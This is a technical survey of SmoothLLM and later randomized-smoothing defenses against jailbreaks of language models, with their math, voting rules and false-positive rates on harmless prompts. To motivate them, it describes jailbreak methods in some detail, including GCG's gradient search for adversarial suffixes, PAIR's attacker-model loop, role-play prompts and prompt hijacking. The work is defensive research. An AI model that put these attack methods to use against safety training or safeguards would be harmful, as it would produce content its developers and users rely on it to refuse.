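# SmoothLLM and randomized prompt-perturbation defenses for language models

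## Jailbreak prompts and the idea of voting over noisy copies

SmoothLLM is a defense for language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Robey, Wong and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *SmoothLLM* in October 2023. The defense makes several copies of an incoming prompt, changes some characters of each copy at random, runs the model on all of them and uses a vote over the responses to decide what the user gets. Later defenses keep the copies and the vote but alter the prompt in other ways, such as by deleting parts of it or rewording it. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers call it randomized smoothing and where it has a mathematical guarantee.

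### What a jailbreak gets around

Developers of chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude first train a model on a large body of text, then use human preferences and feedback from other AI systems to fine-tune it to refuse certain categories of request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call the behaviors a model is trained to avoid "restricted behaviors". Most are harmful, such as aiding a crime or writing misinformation, but they can also include leaking personal information. The paper defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which asks for a restricted behavior, by submitting a modified prompt P′. Its running example is a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign, which GPT-4 refuses to answer when asked directly.

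The older literature studied attacks that cause image classifiers to make mistakes. A jailbreak instead gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, which the model often does quite competently.

It is less clear why the refusals fail. Wei and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In "competing objectives", the prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly and its training to refuse, for example by demanding a cheerful opening line after which a refusal would read very strangely. In "mismatched generalization", the prompt takes a form that the model can read but that safety training probably never covered, such as an encoded message. Attacks built on these mechanisms succeeded on all 32 prompts that Wei and colleagues had adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The details of the prompt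 mattered, since the attack on GPT-4 stopped working when they replaced the demanded opening with a plain greeting. Still, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis and describes the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) later reported support for mismatched generalization from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

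### Suffixes found by search and jailbreaks in plain language

Until mid-2023 most working jailbreaks came from people writing them by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the job with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attack leaves the harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that usually looks like gibberish. The search does not aim at any particular harmful text. It aims at the start of the reply, a short phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The quantity to minimize is

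$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{agreeing phrase} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}),$$

which falls as the phrase becomes more likely. Repeating the request inside the phrase matters, since a suffix could otherwise win by changing the subject to something harmless.

In each round of the search, the algorithm uses the model's gradients to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each position in a 20-token suffix, and it keeps the best 256 for each position. It then draws 512 random single-token replacements from that pool, runs the model on each one to get the true loss, and keeps the best. Over 500 rounds, this takes about 256,000 model evaluations for one suffix. The search also requires the model's weights, so the attacker has to work on an open model.

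Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B, a small open model trained on ChatGPT outputs, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful instructions, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 56. A single suffix optimized over 25 instructions at once worked on 98% of 100 new instructions for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2. Suffixes made on open models also worked on some closed ones. An attack counted as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked, and by that measure the success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

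Semantic jailbreaks work through their meaning. The best-known early ones, such as "DAN", ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) automated semantic jailbreaks as well with Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A second language model, the attacker, writes a candidate prompt that uses a logical appeal, an endorsement by some authority, or a role-play. The target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and if the attempt failed, the attacker reads the whole exchange and tries again. The target sees only the latest prompt.

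PAIR needs no gradients and very few queries. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel, each at most three rounds long, so an attack used at most 90 queries. On Vicuna-13B it succeeded for 88% of requests, with an average of 10 queries per success. It did far worse on Llama-2 (4%) and never succeeded on Claude 2. PAIR's fluent prompts also transferred better between models than GCG's strings. Among prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

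SmoothLLM and PAIR share four authors (Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas) and appeared within days of each other. The four therefore knew from the start that some jailbreaks don't use a gibberish suffix, but SmoothLLM builds its argument around those that do.

### Who decides that a jailbreak happened

Every number above depends on a judge, the rule or model that labels a response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if not. Robey and colleagues write the judge as a function JB. For a collection of n requests $G_j$ with suffixes $S_j$, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs whose response the judge labels 1:

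$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}([G_j; S_j])\big).$$

The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in evaluating JB. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and they concede that judging this may take a human. A keyword rule is a simpler substitute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives a version with 29 phrases, mostly apologies and statements of inability, and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. This rule misclassifies a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" as a refusal and a nonsensical reply as a jailbreak.

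Chao and colleagues compared six automatic jailbreak judges with the majority label of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4 matched the majority label 88% of the time. The keyword rule matched it 80% of the time and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open classifier that they went on to use in their experiments, wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

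As a result, success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 99% in the paper that introduced it and 56% in the PAIR paper. The two papers used different judges, model sizes and sets of requests, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

The keyword rule can misjudge defenses that scramble prompts. Robey and colleagues found that Llama-2, given a heavily altered prompt, sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. This reply is harmless, but the rule scores it as a jailbreak because it contains none of the listed phrases. The error can make a noisy defense look worse than it is. It can also distort SmoothLLM's vote, which relies on a judge to classify the responses.

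### Voting over noisy images

Randomized smoothing was developed for an older problem, attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can usually make a classifier name the wrong object by changing the pixels in a way no person would notice. Many early defenses did well in tests but failed against stronger attacks, so researchers looked for defenses whose robustness they could prove.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first such proof for smoothing. Differential privacy adds randomness to a database query so that altering one record can shift the distribution of answers only by a bounded amount. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If random noise inside the network makes its scores differentially private, a small change to the pixels can shift the average scores only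 by a bounded amount. If the top label leads by more than that, no change up to the given size can alter the prediction.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, simplified the method and found the exact size of the guarantee. Take any classifier f. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, ask f for a label, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

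$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning label comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then g gives the same label for every altered image $x+\delta$ whose change δ has a length (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

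where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so no classifier's vote can differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues calculated the radius for the worst possible classifier, whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds δ, so the guarantee also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

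The method also takes a lot of computation, and its guarantees are rather modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. For scale, a change twice that size is enough to move a thousand pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary accuracy was 67% at that setting. With enough noise to certify a radius of 2.0, it fell to 57%, and only 19% of images were certified. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and still left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The classifier also had to be trained on noisy images, since one trained only on clean photographs will not reliably recognize noisy ones. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) later raised the share certified at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

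### From images to prompts

A character can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened, so noise in text consists of replacements, insertions or deletions, and the distance between two prompts is a count of edits. Researchers had already applied smoothing to text classifiers. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) voted over copies with random word substitutions and could certify that no exchange of synonyms would change the label. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) randomly masked words.

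Those methods assume that the attacker changes little. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to be subtle, since no human has to be fooled, and that a suffix can be longer than the request it follows. The GCG prompts that Robey and colleagues collected for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. A guarantee that covers small edits to the bare request would not cover such a prompt. Noise added to a prompt therefore has to damage a long adversarial string while leaving the request readable, rather than mask a small disturbance as it does in an image.

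The outputs also differ. An image classifier gives each photograph one label from a fixed list, and labels are easy to count, but two refusals from a language model may share hardly a sentence. SmoothLLM therefore takes a majority vote over the judge's verdicts, each 1 or 0, and returns one of the responses whose verdict matches the majority.

A jailbreak defense can have a narrower guarantee than an image classifier. An attacker may want to change an image's label to any other, but Kumar and colleagues observe that nobody has much reason to disguise a harmless question as a harmful one just to get it refused. The guarantee therefore needs to cover only harmful requests, and the defense's effect on harmless ones can be measured. Their own method, erase-and-check, uses this asymmetry. It deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways and, without needing a majority vote, flags the prompt if a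 safety filter flags any of the shortened versions.

Robey and colleagues set four aims for a defense against jailbreaks. Attack mitigation means lowering the success rate of attacks, both in tests and provably, including attacks designed with the defense in mind. Non-conservatism means that the model must stay useful, since a model could also avoid jailbreaks by never answering. Efficiency means avoiding retraining and adding few queries. Compatibility means that the defense should work on any model, including closed ones available only through a paid interface. The first three aims closely match complaints that Zou and colleagues had made a few months earlier about defenses for image classifiers. They said almost nobody uses those defenses because they are slow, reduce accuracy and stop only a narrow class of attacks.

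These aims conflict, and the ban on retraining makes the conflict sharper. Cohen and colleagues could train their classifier to handle noise, but SmoothLLM must use the model as it is and rely on its existing ability to handle misspelled text. The defense therefore depends on the assumption that some level of noise disrupts a jailbreak but leaves an ordinary question answerable.

There is a decent reason to expect random character changes to break GCG suffixes. The search picks each token for its effect alongside the exact tokens around it, and the loss doesn't measure whether the suffix still works after a typo. But if a model can still follow a harmless question with some wrong letters in it, it can probably follow a role-play prompt with similar errors.

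## Character noise and random dropping

SmoothLLM alters characters across the whole prompt because it has no information about whether the prompt contains an adversarial suffix or where one begins. Two other defenses from 2023, RA-LLM and JailGuard, also run the model on altered copies of the prompt, but they count different things in the responses, and this choice has a large effect on how they treat harmless prompts.

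### Altering characters and taking a vote

Robey and colleagues define three kinds of noise, which they call swap, insert and patch. Each draws new characters at random from an alphabet of 100 printable characters, which includes digits, punctuation and white space as well as letters. The perturbation rate q fixes how many characters change. In a prompt of m characters the number is M, which is qm rounded down. Swap picks M positions at random and replaces the character at each. Patch replaces M characters in a row, starting at a random place. Insert picks M positions and adds a new character after each one, so the prompt gets longer. (The paper's text describes insertion this way. Its pseudocode, read literally, overwrites existing characters, which would make insert nearly the same as swap.)

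Swap and patch noise change the same number of characters, but swap scatters the changes across the prompt while patch puts them in one continuous block. The average GCG prompt for Llama-2 has 73 characters of request followed by 95 of suffix, so setting q to 10% makes M 16. Swap noise puts about 9 of the 16 changes in the suffix on average, and the chance that it misses the suffix is less than one in a million. A patch has 153 possible starting points, and from 58 of them it falls entirely within the request, so about 38% of patched copies would still contain the whole suffix unchanged. A patch is probably better for an ordinary question, though, because it garbles one phrase and leaves the rest readable.

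SmoothLLM then works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and apply fresh noise to each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have the judge label each response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
4. Compare the share of 1s with the margin γ to get the vote V, which is also 1 or 0.
5. Pick one response at random from those whose label equals V, and return it to the user.

The vote in step 4 is

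$$V = \mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\right],$$

where $Q_j$ is the j-th altered copy and $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. Robey and colleagues set γ to 1/2 unless they say otherwise, and most of their tests against attacks use at most 10 copies. The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as 0. With only two copies, an attack has to jailbreak the model on both of them to win the vote.

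Suppose SmoothLLM receives the average GCG prompt described above and makes five copies with swap noise. In four of them, the noise breaks the suffix, and the model refuses the misspelled harmful request. In the other, the noise leaves intact whatever made the suffix effective, and the model complies. The labels are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the share of 1s is 1/5, V is 0, and the user gets one of the four refusals.

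If the suffix had still worked in three of the five copies, the share would be 3/5, V would be 1, and SmoothLLM would return one of the three harmful answers. Its protection depends entirely on the model's replies to the altered copies, because the algorithm has no refusal message of its own and no step that blocks a prompt.

The harmless question "Which planet has the most moons?" has 32 characters, so swap noise at 10% changes three of them in each copy. The responses below are invented, but their labels follow from the rules of two judges. The keyword judge labels a response 1 whenever it contains no refusal phrase, and the other judge recognizes harmful content.

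| Altered copy | Response | Keyword rule | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whi#h planet has the mosk moonsR | Names Saturn | 1 | 0 |
| Which plaRet ha7 the most mo9ns? | Names Saturn | 1 | 0 |
| Wh;ch planet hasQthe most muons? | Apologizes and calls the question unclear | 0 | 0 |
| Which p5anet has tze most moo%s? | Names Saturn | 1 | 0 |
| WhichKplanet hat the most moons! | Names Saturn | 1 | 0 |

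The keyword rule labels four correct answers about Saturn as jailbreaks, so the share is 4/5 and V is 1. The user still gets one of the four correct answers despite the wrong labels, because SmoothLLM uses V only to determine which responses to choose from. With the harm judge, all five labels are 0 and V is 0, so SmoothLLM chooses among all five responses and the user has a one-in-five chance of getting the apology.

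So the same algorithm behaves differently depending on the judge, and Robey and colleagues used several. They paired each attack with the judge that the attack's developers had used: the keyword rule for GCG, Llama Guard for PAIR, and GPT-4 for two later suffix attacks. SmoothLLM votes on whether the model refused when it uses the keyword rule, and on whether the model wrote something harmful when it uses the other judges.

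When the prompt is an attack, the keyword rule also gives a 1 to the model's confused replies to heavily altered copies, which can let a harmful answer through. Suppose that two of five responses are refusals, two are confused replies, and one is a harmful answer. The share of 1s is 3/5, so V is 1 and SmoothLLM returns the harmful answer one time in three, even though the attack worked on only one copy. A judge that distinguished confused replies from harmful ones would have given a share of 1/5. Robey and colleagues conclude that q should stay low enough for the altered prompt to keep its meaning.

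### Dropping tokens and counting refusals

Cao, Cao and colleagues introduced RA-LLM (Robustly Aligned LLM) in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* in September 2023, shortly before SmoothLLM appeared. The SmoothLLM preprint claims to present the first algorithm designed against jailbreaks, but the abstract of the 2025 journal version calls it only "an algorithm". RA-LLM relies on the fact that a safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests when someone asks directly. If random deletions break the part of the prompt that suppresses the refusal, the refusal should return, and a program can check for it, so RA-LLM needs no judge of harmful content.

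The model first answers the original prompt in the normal way. If this answer is already a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the request and stops. Otherwise it makes n copies of the prompt, deletes a random share p of the tokens from each, and runs the model on them. A simple check looks for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I can not". Write $s_i$ = 1 if the response to copy i opens with a refusal and $s_i$ = 0 if it doesn't. RA-LLM rejects the request if

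$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i > t,$$

and otherwise returns the answer it generated at the start, to the prompt exactly as the user wrote it. The defaults are n = 20 copies, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2.

A refusal is nearly always recognizable from its opening words, so the model generates only 10 tokens for each copy. RA-LLM can also stop early once the remaining copies can't change the outcome.

Deleting tokens damages a prompt differently from changing characters. One wrong letter usually makes a word split into different tokens, so character noise fills the prompt with new fragments. When Robey and colleagues tried to run GCG on an average over altered copies, they found that the copies no longer had the same number of tokens. Dropping tokens removes some words but leaves most of the rest intact. A 20-token GCG suffix loses about six tokens at the default rate, and the request loses a similar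 proportion of its words.

One copy is rarely enough to decide. Cao and colleagues give examples in which the model refused one shortened copy of an attack prompt but complied with another. RA-LLM differs most from SmoothLLM in how many refusals it takes to stop an attack. Suppose an attack still works on 60% of altered copies and the model refuses the rest. SmoothLLM with γ = 1/2 will usually let it through, since most copies jailbreak the model. RA-LLM would get about 8 refusals in 20, twice its threshold, and reject the request.

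Cao and colleagues advise against setting t to zero, which would reject a prompt after a single refusal, because deletion can remove information that a harmless question needs. They give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?" The model may then say it can't answer, and the check can mistake this for a safety refusal. They suggest training models to begin every safety refusal with a dedicated token. The check would then need only one token per copy and wouldn't confuse the two kinds of reply, but this would require the retraining that these defenses were meant to avoid.

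The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. The algorithm rejects a prompt when the share of refusals is above 0.2, which means at least five out of 20, but the appendix on running time sets the threshold at four. This one-refusal difference has a noticeable effect on harmless prompts, as a calculation below shows.

RA-LLM relies on the model's own refusals to identify forbidden requests. Unlike a harm classifier, it therefore also covers requests that the model refuses for other reasons, such as privacy. However, it adds no protection against harmful requests that the model would answer even without a jailbreak.

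### Looking for disagreement

Some attacks produce neither harmful text nor a refusal. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter built on a language model. An attacker takes a lottery scam and adds an instruction that makes the model evaluate some other text, and the model replies "Not spam". A harm judge would not flag this reply, and it contains no refusal phrase. Zhang and colleagues call this a hijacking attack, and they wanted one detector for both hijacking and jailbreaks.

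JailGuard measures whether the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt agree with each other. The reasoning is that small edits barely change the answer to an ordinary question but sometimes break an attack, and the model then writes something quite different.

JailGuard makes eight altered copies by default and collects the eight responses. It turns each response into a vector by averaging standard word vectors, which place words with related meanings near each other. It then calculates the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every two responses, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Each response now has a row of similarities to all the responses, and JailGuard rescales the row to add up to 1:

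$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{l} S_{il}}.$$

The last step compares the rows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

If any $D_{ij}$ reaches the threshold θ, which is 0.02 for text, JailGuard flags the prompt as an attack.

Suppose four of five responses are refusals and one is a harmful answer, and the refusals have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.6 to the harmful answer. The divergence between any two refusals is then about 0.0006, and between a refusal and the harmful answer it is 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the direction. JailGuard would easily flag this prompt. With the similarity between refusals unchanged, the harmful answer would be exactly at the threshold if its similarity to them were about 0.77. JailGuard doesn't take a majority vote,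 so one response that differs enough from the rest is sufficient to flag a prompt.

If the model refuses every altered copy of an attack, the responses agree, and their divergence is as low as for a harmless question. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that flags the prompt if all the responses contain refusal phrases. JailGuard has no similar fix for an attack that works on every copy, so it lets the attack pass because those responses also agree. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM would let it pass too, because all three defenses depend on the noise breaking the attack at least some of the time.

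JailGuard uses more kinds of noise than SmoothLLM. For text, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight "mutators", which replace, insert or delete characters, scatter punctuation, substitute synonyms, or translate the whole prompt into a random language and back. Much of the character noise is light. The basic replacement mutator has only a 0.5% chance of acting on each character, though each time it acts, it overwrites six characters with the string "[Mask]". A 32-character question has an 85% chance of staying unchanged, while a role-play prompt of 2,000 characters would get about ten masks.

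Zhang and colleagues noticed that long role-play jailbreaks repeat words. In one well-known prompt, the character's name, AIM, occurs 19 times. The two targeted mutators therefore count how often each word occurs, add up these counts for each sentence, and alter characters in the three highest-scoring sentences five times as often as elsewhere. By default, JailGuard makes each copy with targeted insertion (52% of the time), punctuation (24%) or translation (24%). An optimization program chose these proportions on 70% of the paper's own dataset, and the threshold of 0.02 also comes from a 70% sample. Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning the settings for each model. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which re-implemented JailGuard for models that read both text and images, lists the same eight copies and thresholds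 as its defaults.

### What happens to a harmless prompt

| | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the noise alters | q% of the characters | 30% of the tokens, by deletion | Characters, punctuation or the wording of the whole prompt |
| What the defense counts | Responses that the judge labels jailbreaks | Responses that open with a refusal | Differences between responses |
| What it takes to stop an attack (usual settings) | At least half the responses labeled 0 | More than 20% refusals | One pair of responses far enough apart, or refusals throughout |
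| What the user gets if the defense finds no attack | A response to an altered copy | The response to the original prompt | The response to the original prompt |

The last row shows an important trade-off. Standard SmoothLLM never shows the user an answer to the original prompt, so the noise affects every user, if only by giving them an answer to misspelled text. (Robey and colleagues also tried a variant with a tilted vote that can return an answer to the original prompt.) RA-LLM and JailGuard use the altered copies only to decide whether to answer. A harmless prompt that passes gets the same answer it would have got without the defense, but one that fails gets no answer.

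How often a harmless prompt is flagged as an attack depends on whether the defense counts refusals or harmful responses. The noise sometimes makes an ordinary question unanswerable, and the model replies with an apology. A defense that counts refusals treats this apology as evidence of an attack. Counting harmful responses avoids this error because the apology is harmless.

Real safety refusals can cause the same problem. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question, but deletion can shorten it to "How do I kill a?", which a cautious model may well refuse. RA-LLM would add this refusal to its count. A harm judge would score both the refusal and a correct answer about Python as 0, so SmoothLLM could not misclassify the question as an attack, but it might return the refusal as its final response.

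The rules can give very different results for the same harmless question. If each altered copy has an independent 10% chance of drawing an apology, and the model otherwise answers normally, SmoothLLM with a harm judge returns an apology 10% of the time, because it picks at random among all the responses. With the keyword rule and ten copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least five responses are apologies, which happens about 0.2% of the time. RA-LLM rejects the question 4% of the time if rejection takes five refusals, and 13% if it takes four. JailGuard flags the question 57% of the time if an apology differs enough from an ordinary answer to reach θ, because one apology among eight responses is then enough.

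These figures compare the counting rules, not the defenses as people would run them, because the 10% would vary with the kind of noise. Deleting 30% of the tokens is likely to confuse a model more often than JailGuard's occasional masks would. The keyword rule's good result is also limited, because the rule screens out only confused replies that contain a listed phrase. If the model misreads an altered question and answers a different one without using a listed phrase, the rule labels the response 1 like any other answer, and SmoothLLM may return it.

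Zhang and colleagues ran JailGuard and SmoothLLM on the same 6,000 harmless prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the model. Calculated from their reported accuracy, precision and recall, JailGuard with its default mix of mutators stopped about 14% of these prompts, and SmoothLLM with swap noise at 10% stopped about 6%. The order agrees with the calculation above. JailGuard's share would probably be somewhat higher on new prompts, because Zhang and colleagues had used some of the 6,000 to choose its settings.

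The type of noise also mattered. JailGuard blocked about 8% of the harmless prompts when it only inserted punctuation at random, and about 28% when it substituted synonyms. Zhang and colleagues explain that a synonym can subtly change a question's meaning, so the model answers a different question. A defense that measures disagreement between responses can't distinguish this from the disagreement that occurs when noise disrupts an attack.

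## Smoothing by rewriting, repair and embedding noise

SmoothLLM answers a misspelled version of the user's prompt, and in the journal version of their paper Robey and colleagues concede a "small, though non-negligible" trade-off with ordinary performance. Several later defenses keep the altered copies and the vote but try to do less damage to harmless prompts. SemanticSmooth rewords the prompt instead of adding random characters. Self-denoised smoothing and Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing damage the text and then have a language model repair it. RESTA adds noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not to the text itself.

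### Rewriting the prompt

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, argue that character noise can change a prompt so much that the model no longer understands an ordinary question. All four authors of SmoothLLM are among the eight authors of this paper. Their alternative, SemanticSmooth, asks the model itself to rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways:

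- SpellCheck corrects typos and grammar.
- VerbTense puts the verbs into the past tense.
- Synonym replaces verbs and nouns with similar words.
- Translate puts the prompt into French and asks for an answer in English.
- Summarize shortens the prompt.
- Paraphrase rewrites it sentence by sentence.
- Format turns it into a document with headings such as "Task" and "Requirement".

Each transformation is a short instruction to the model, so SemanticSmooth needs no extra model to do the rewriting. For Paraphrase, the model must keep the original intent and leave out no sentence. For Summarize, it must be brief but keep every critical element. The model samples its words at random, so two paraphrases of the same prompt are rarely identical.

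The rest of the procedure follows SmoothLLM, with ten rewritten copies. The user still gets an answer to an altered prompt, but the altered prompt is fluent. Rewritten copies can vary less than copies with character noise. For example, ten spell-checked copies of a prompt without mistakes will be almost identical, so a vote over the responses adds little to a single answer.

Ji and colleagues define their judge as checking whether the model refused for ethical reasons. But to measure attack success, they have GPT-3.5 rate each response from 1, for a refusal, to 10, for a full violation of ethical, legal or safety guidelines. A harmless answer would get a low rating, as a refusal does. If the vote uses the same scale, SemanticSmooth, like SmoothLLM with a harm judge, can return a mistaken refusal even when the model answered most copies well.

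The preprint's abstract describes the robustness as state-of-the-art. In the version published in December 2025, the authors call it "strong".

### Learning which rewrite to use

SpellCheck changes much of a GCG suffix but almost nothing in a PAIR prompt, which rarely contains mistakes. Summarize can cut the story out of a role-play jailbreak, but it can also cut something an ordinary user asked for. SemanticSmooth can choose among the seven transformations at random. Ji and colleagues also trained a policy network that assigns each transformation a probability based on the prompt.

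The trainable part of this network is small. An existing sentence encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and a single added layer turns the vector into seven probabilities. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{attacks},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x')}\big[-\text{JUDGE}(F(T(x')))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{benign},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\text{CORRECT}(F(T(x)))\big],$$

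where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, T is the transformation it picks and F is the language model. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, so the minus sign rewards refusing an attack. CORRECT is 1 if the model handles a harmless prompt correctly and −1 if it doesn't.

Ji and colleagues train the network with policy gradients, a method that tries out choices and raises the probability of those that earned a high reward. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the summaries of a certain attack but only 40% of its spell-checked versions. The expected reward is 0.6 for Summarize and −0.2 for SpellCheck, so the policy shifts toward Summarize for similar prompts. If the model instead handles a harmless instruction correctly 45% of the time after SpellCheck and 30% of the time after Summarize, the expected rewards are −0.1 and −0.4, and the policy shifts toward SpellCheck.

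The training data consists of 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions with format requirements. Each reward depends on one rewritten copy, which takes much less compute than running the whole vote. But the reward is slightly off target because it gives equal weight to raising the refusal rate for an attack from 45% to 55% and from 85% to 95%, although the first improvement helps a majority vote far more.

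For Vicuna, the trained policy favored Summarize and Format on attack prompts and SpellCheck and VerbTense on harmless ones. It also favored heavy rewrites for AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, even though the training data didn't include that attack. This is not very surprising, because AutoDAN prompts are mostly very long and look nothing like the harmless instructions.

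To choose this way, the network has to distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts, so it is in effect an attack detector trained on 150 examples. If a jailbreak looked enough like an ordinary instruction, the network would probably select spell-checking, and the jailbreak would reach the model almost unchanged.

### Masking words and filling them in

Self-denoised smoothing began as a defense for text classifiers in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the group that developed JailGuard). How well smoothing works depends on how well the model handles damaged text, so earlier researchers had fine-tuned the model on noisy text or trained a separate network to remove the noise. Both take a lot of computation for a large language model, and fine-tuning also requires access to its parameters. But a language model can already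 fill in missing words, so it can repair the damaged text itself.

The method replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask marker and asks the model to fill the gaps so that the text is fluent and keeps its meaning. It then runs the model on the completed text, repeats the process with other masks, and takes a vote:

$$g'(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}_{s}\big(f(D(M(x,s))) = c\big).$$

Here M masks the positions s, D fills them in, and f gives a label to the result.

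A repaired prompt can be fluent but differ in meaning from the original. If "planet" and "moons" are masked in "Which planet has the most moons?", the model might complete the question as "Which country has the most people?" and confidently answer that instead. Without the repair, it would be more likely to respond that something was missing. Such errors become more common as fewer words remain, so above a mask rate of 60% the method deletes the masks instead of filling them in and runs the model on the remaining text.

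*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to jailbreaks at mask rates from 5% to 30%, always using the model to fill in the masked words. In a GCG suffix, the model replaces them with text that is fluent in context, which is unlikely to match the tokens found by the GCG search.

Ji and colleagues say the repair helps because, without it, the model starts replying that it doesn't understand the instruction as the noise increases. They count only an explicit refusal as a successful defense, so this reply counts as a failure. After a repair, the model can understand the harmful request and refuse it. Part of the measured improvement therefore comes from the scoring, since a confused reply doesn't help an attacker either, although it is also unhelpful to an ordinary user.

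### Disrupting, then repairing

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, put SmoothLLM's noise and SemanticSmooth's rewrites in sequence. The defense works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and disrupt q% of each, either with SmoothLLM's character noise or by inserting, deleting or substituting whole words.
2. Rewrite each disrupted copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations, chosen at random or by a policy network.
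3. Run the model on the rewritten copies and have a judge label each response as an acceptance or a refusal.
4. If more than half are acceptances, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals at random.

The policy network is similar to SemanticSmooth's, with three layers and a reward that adds defense success on attacks to usefulness on harmless prompts.

Lin and colleagues argue that a model isn't trained on text like SmoothLLM's altered prompts, so its response to them is hard to predict. Rewriting turns the damaged prompt back into ordinary language. They say this repair doesn't restore the attack's original wording, because the noise makes local changes to a few words, while the rewrite expresses the overall meaning of the whole prompt in new words.

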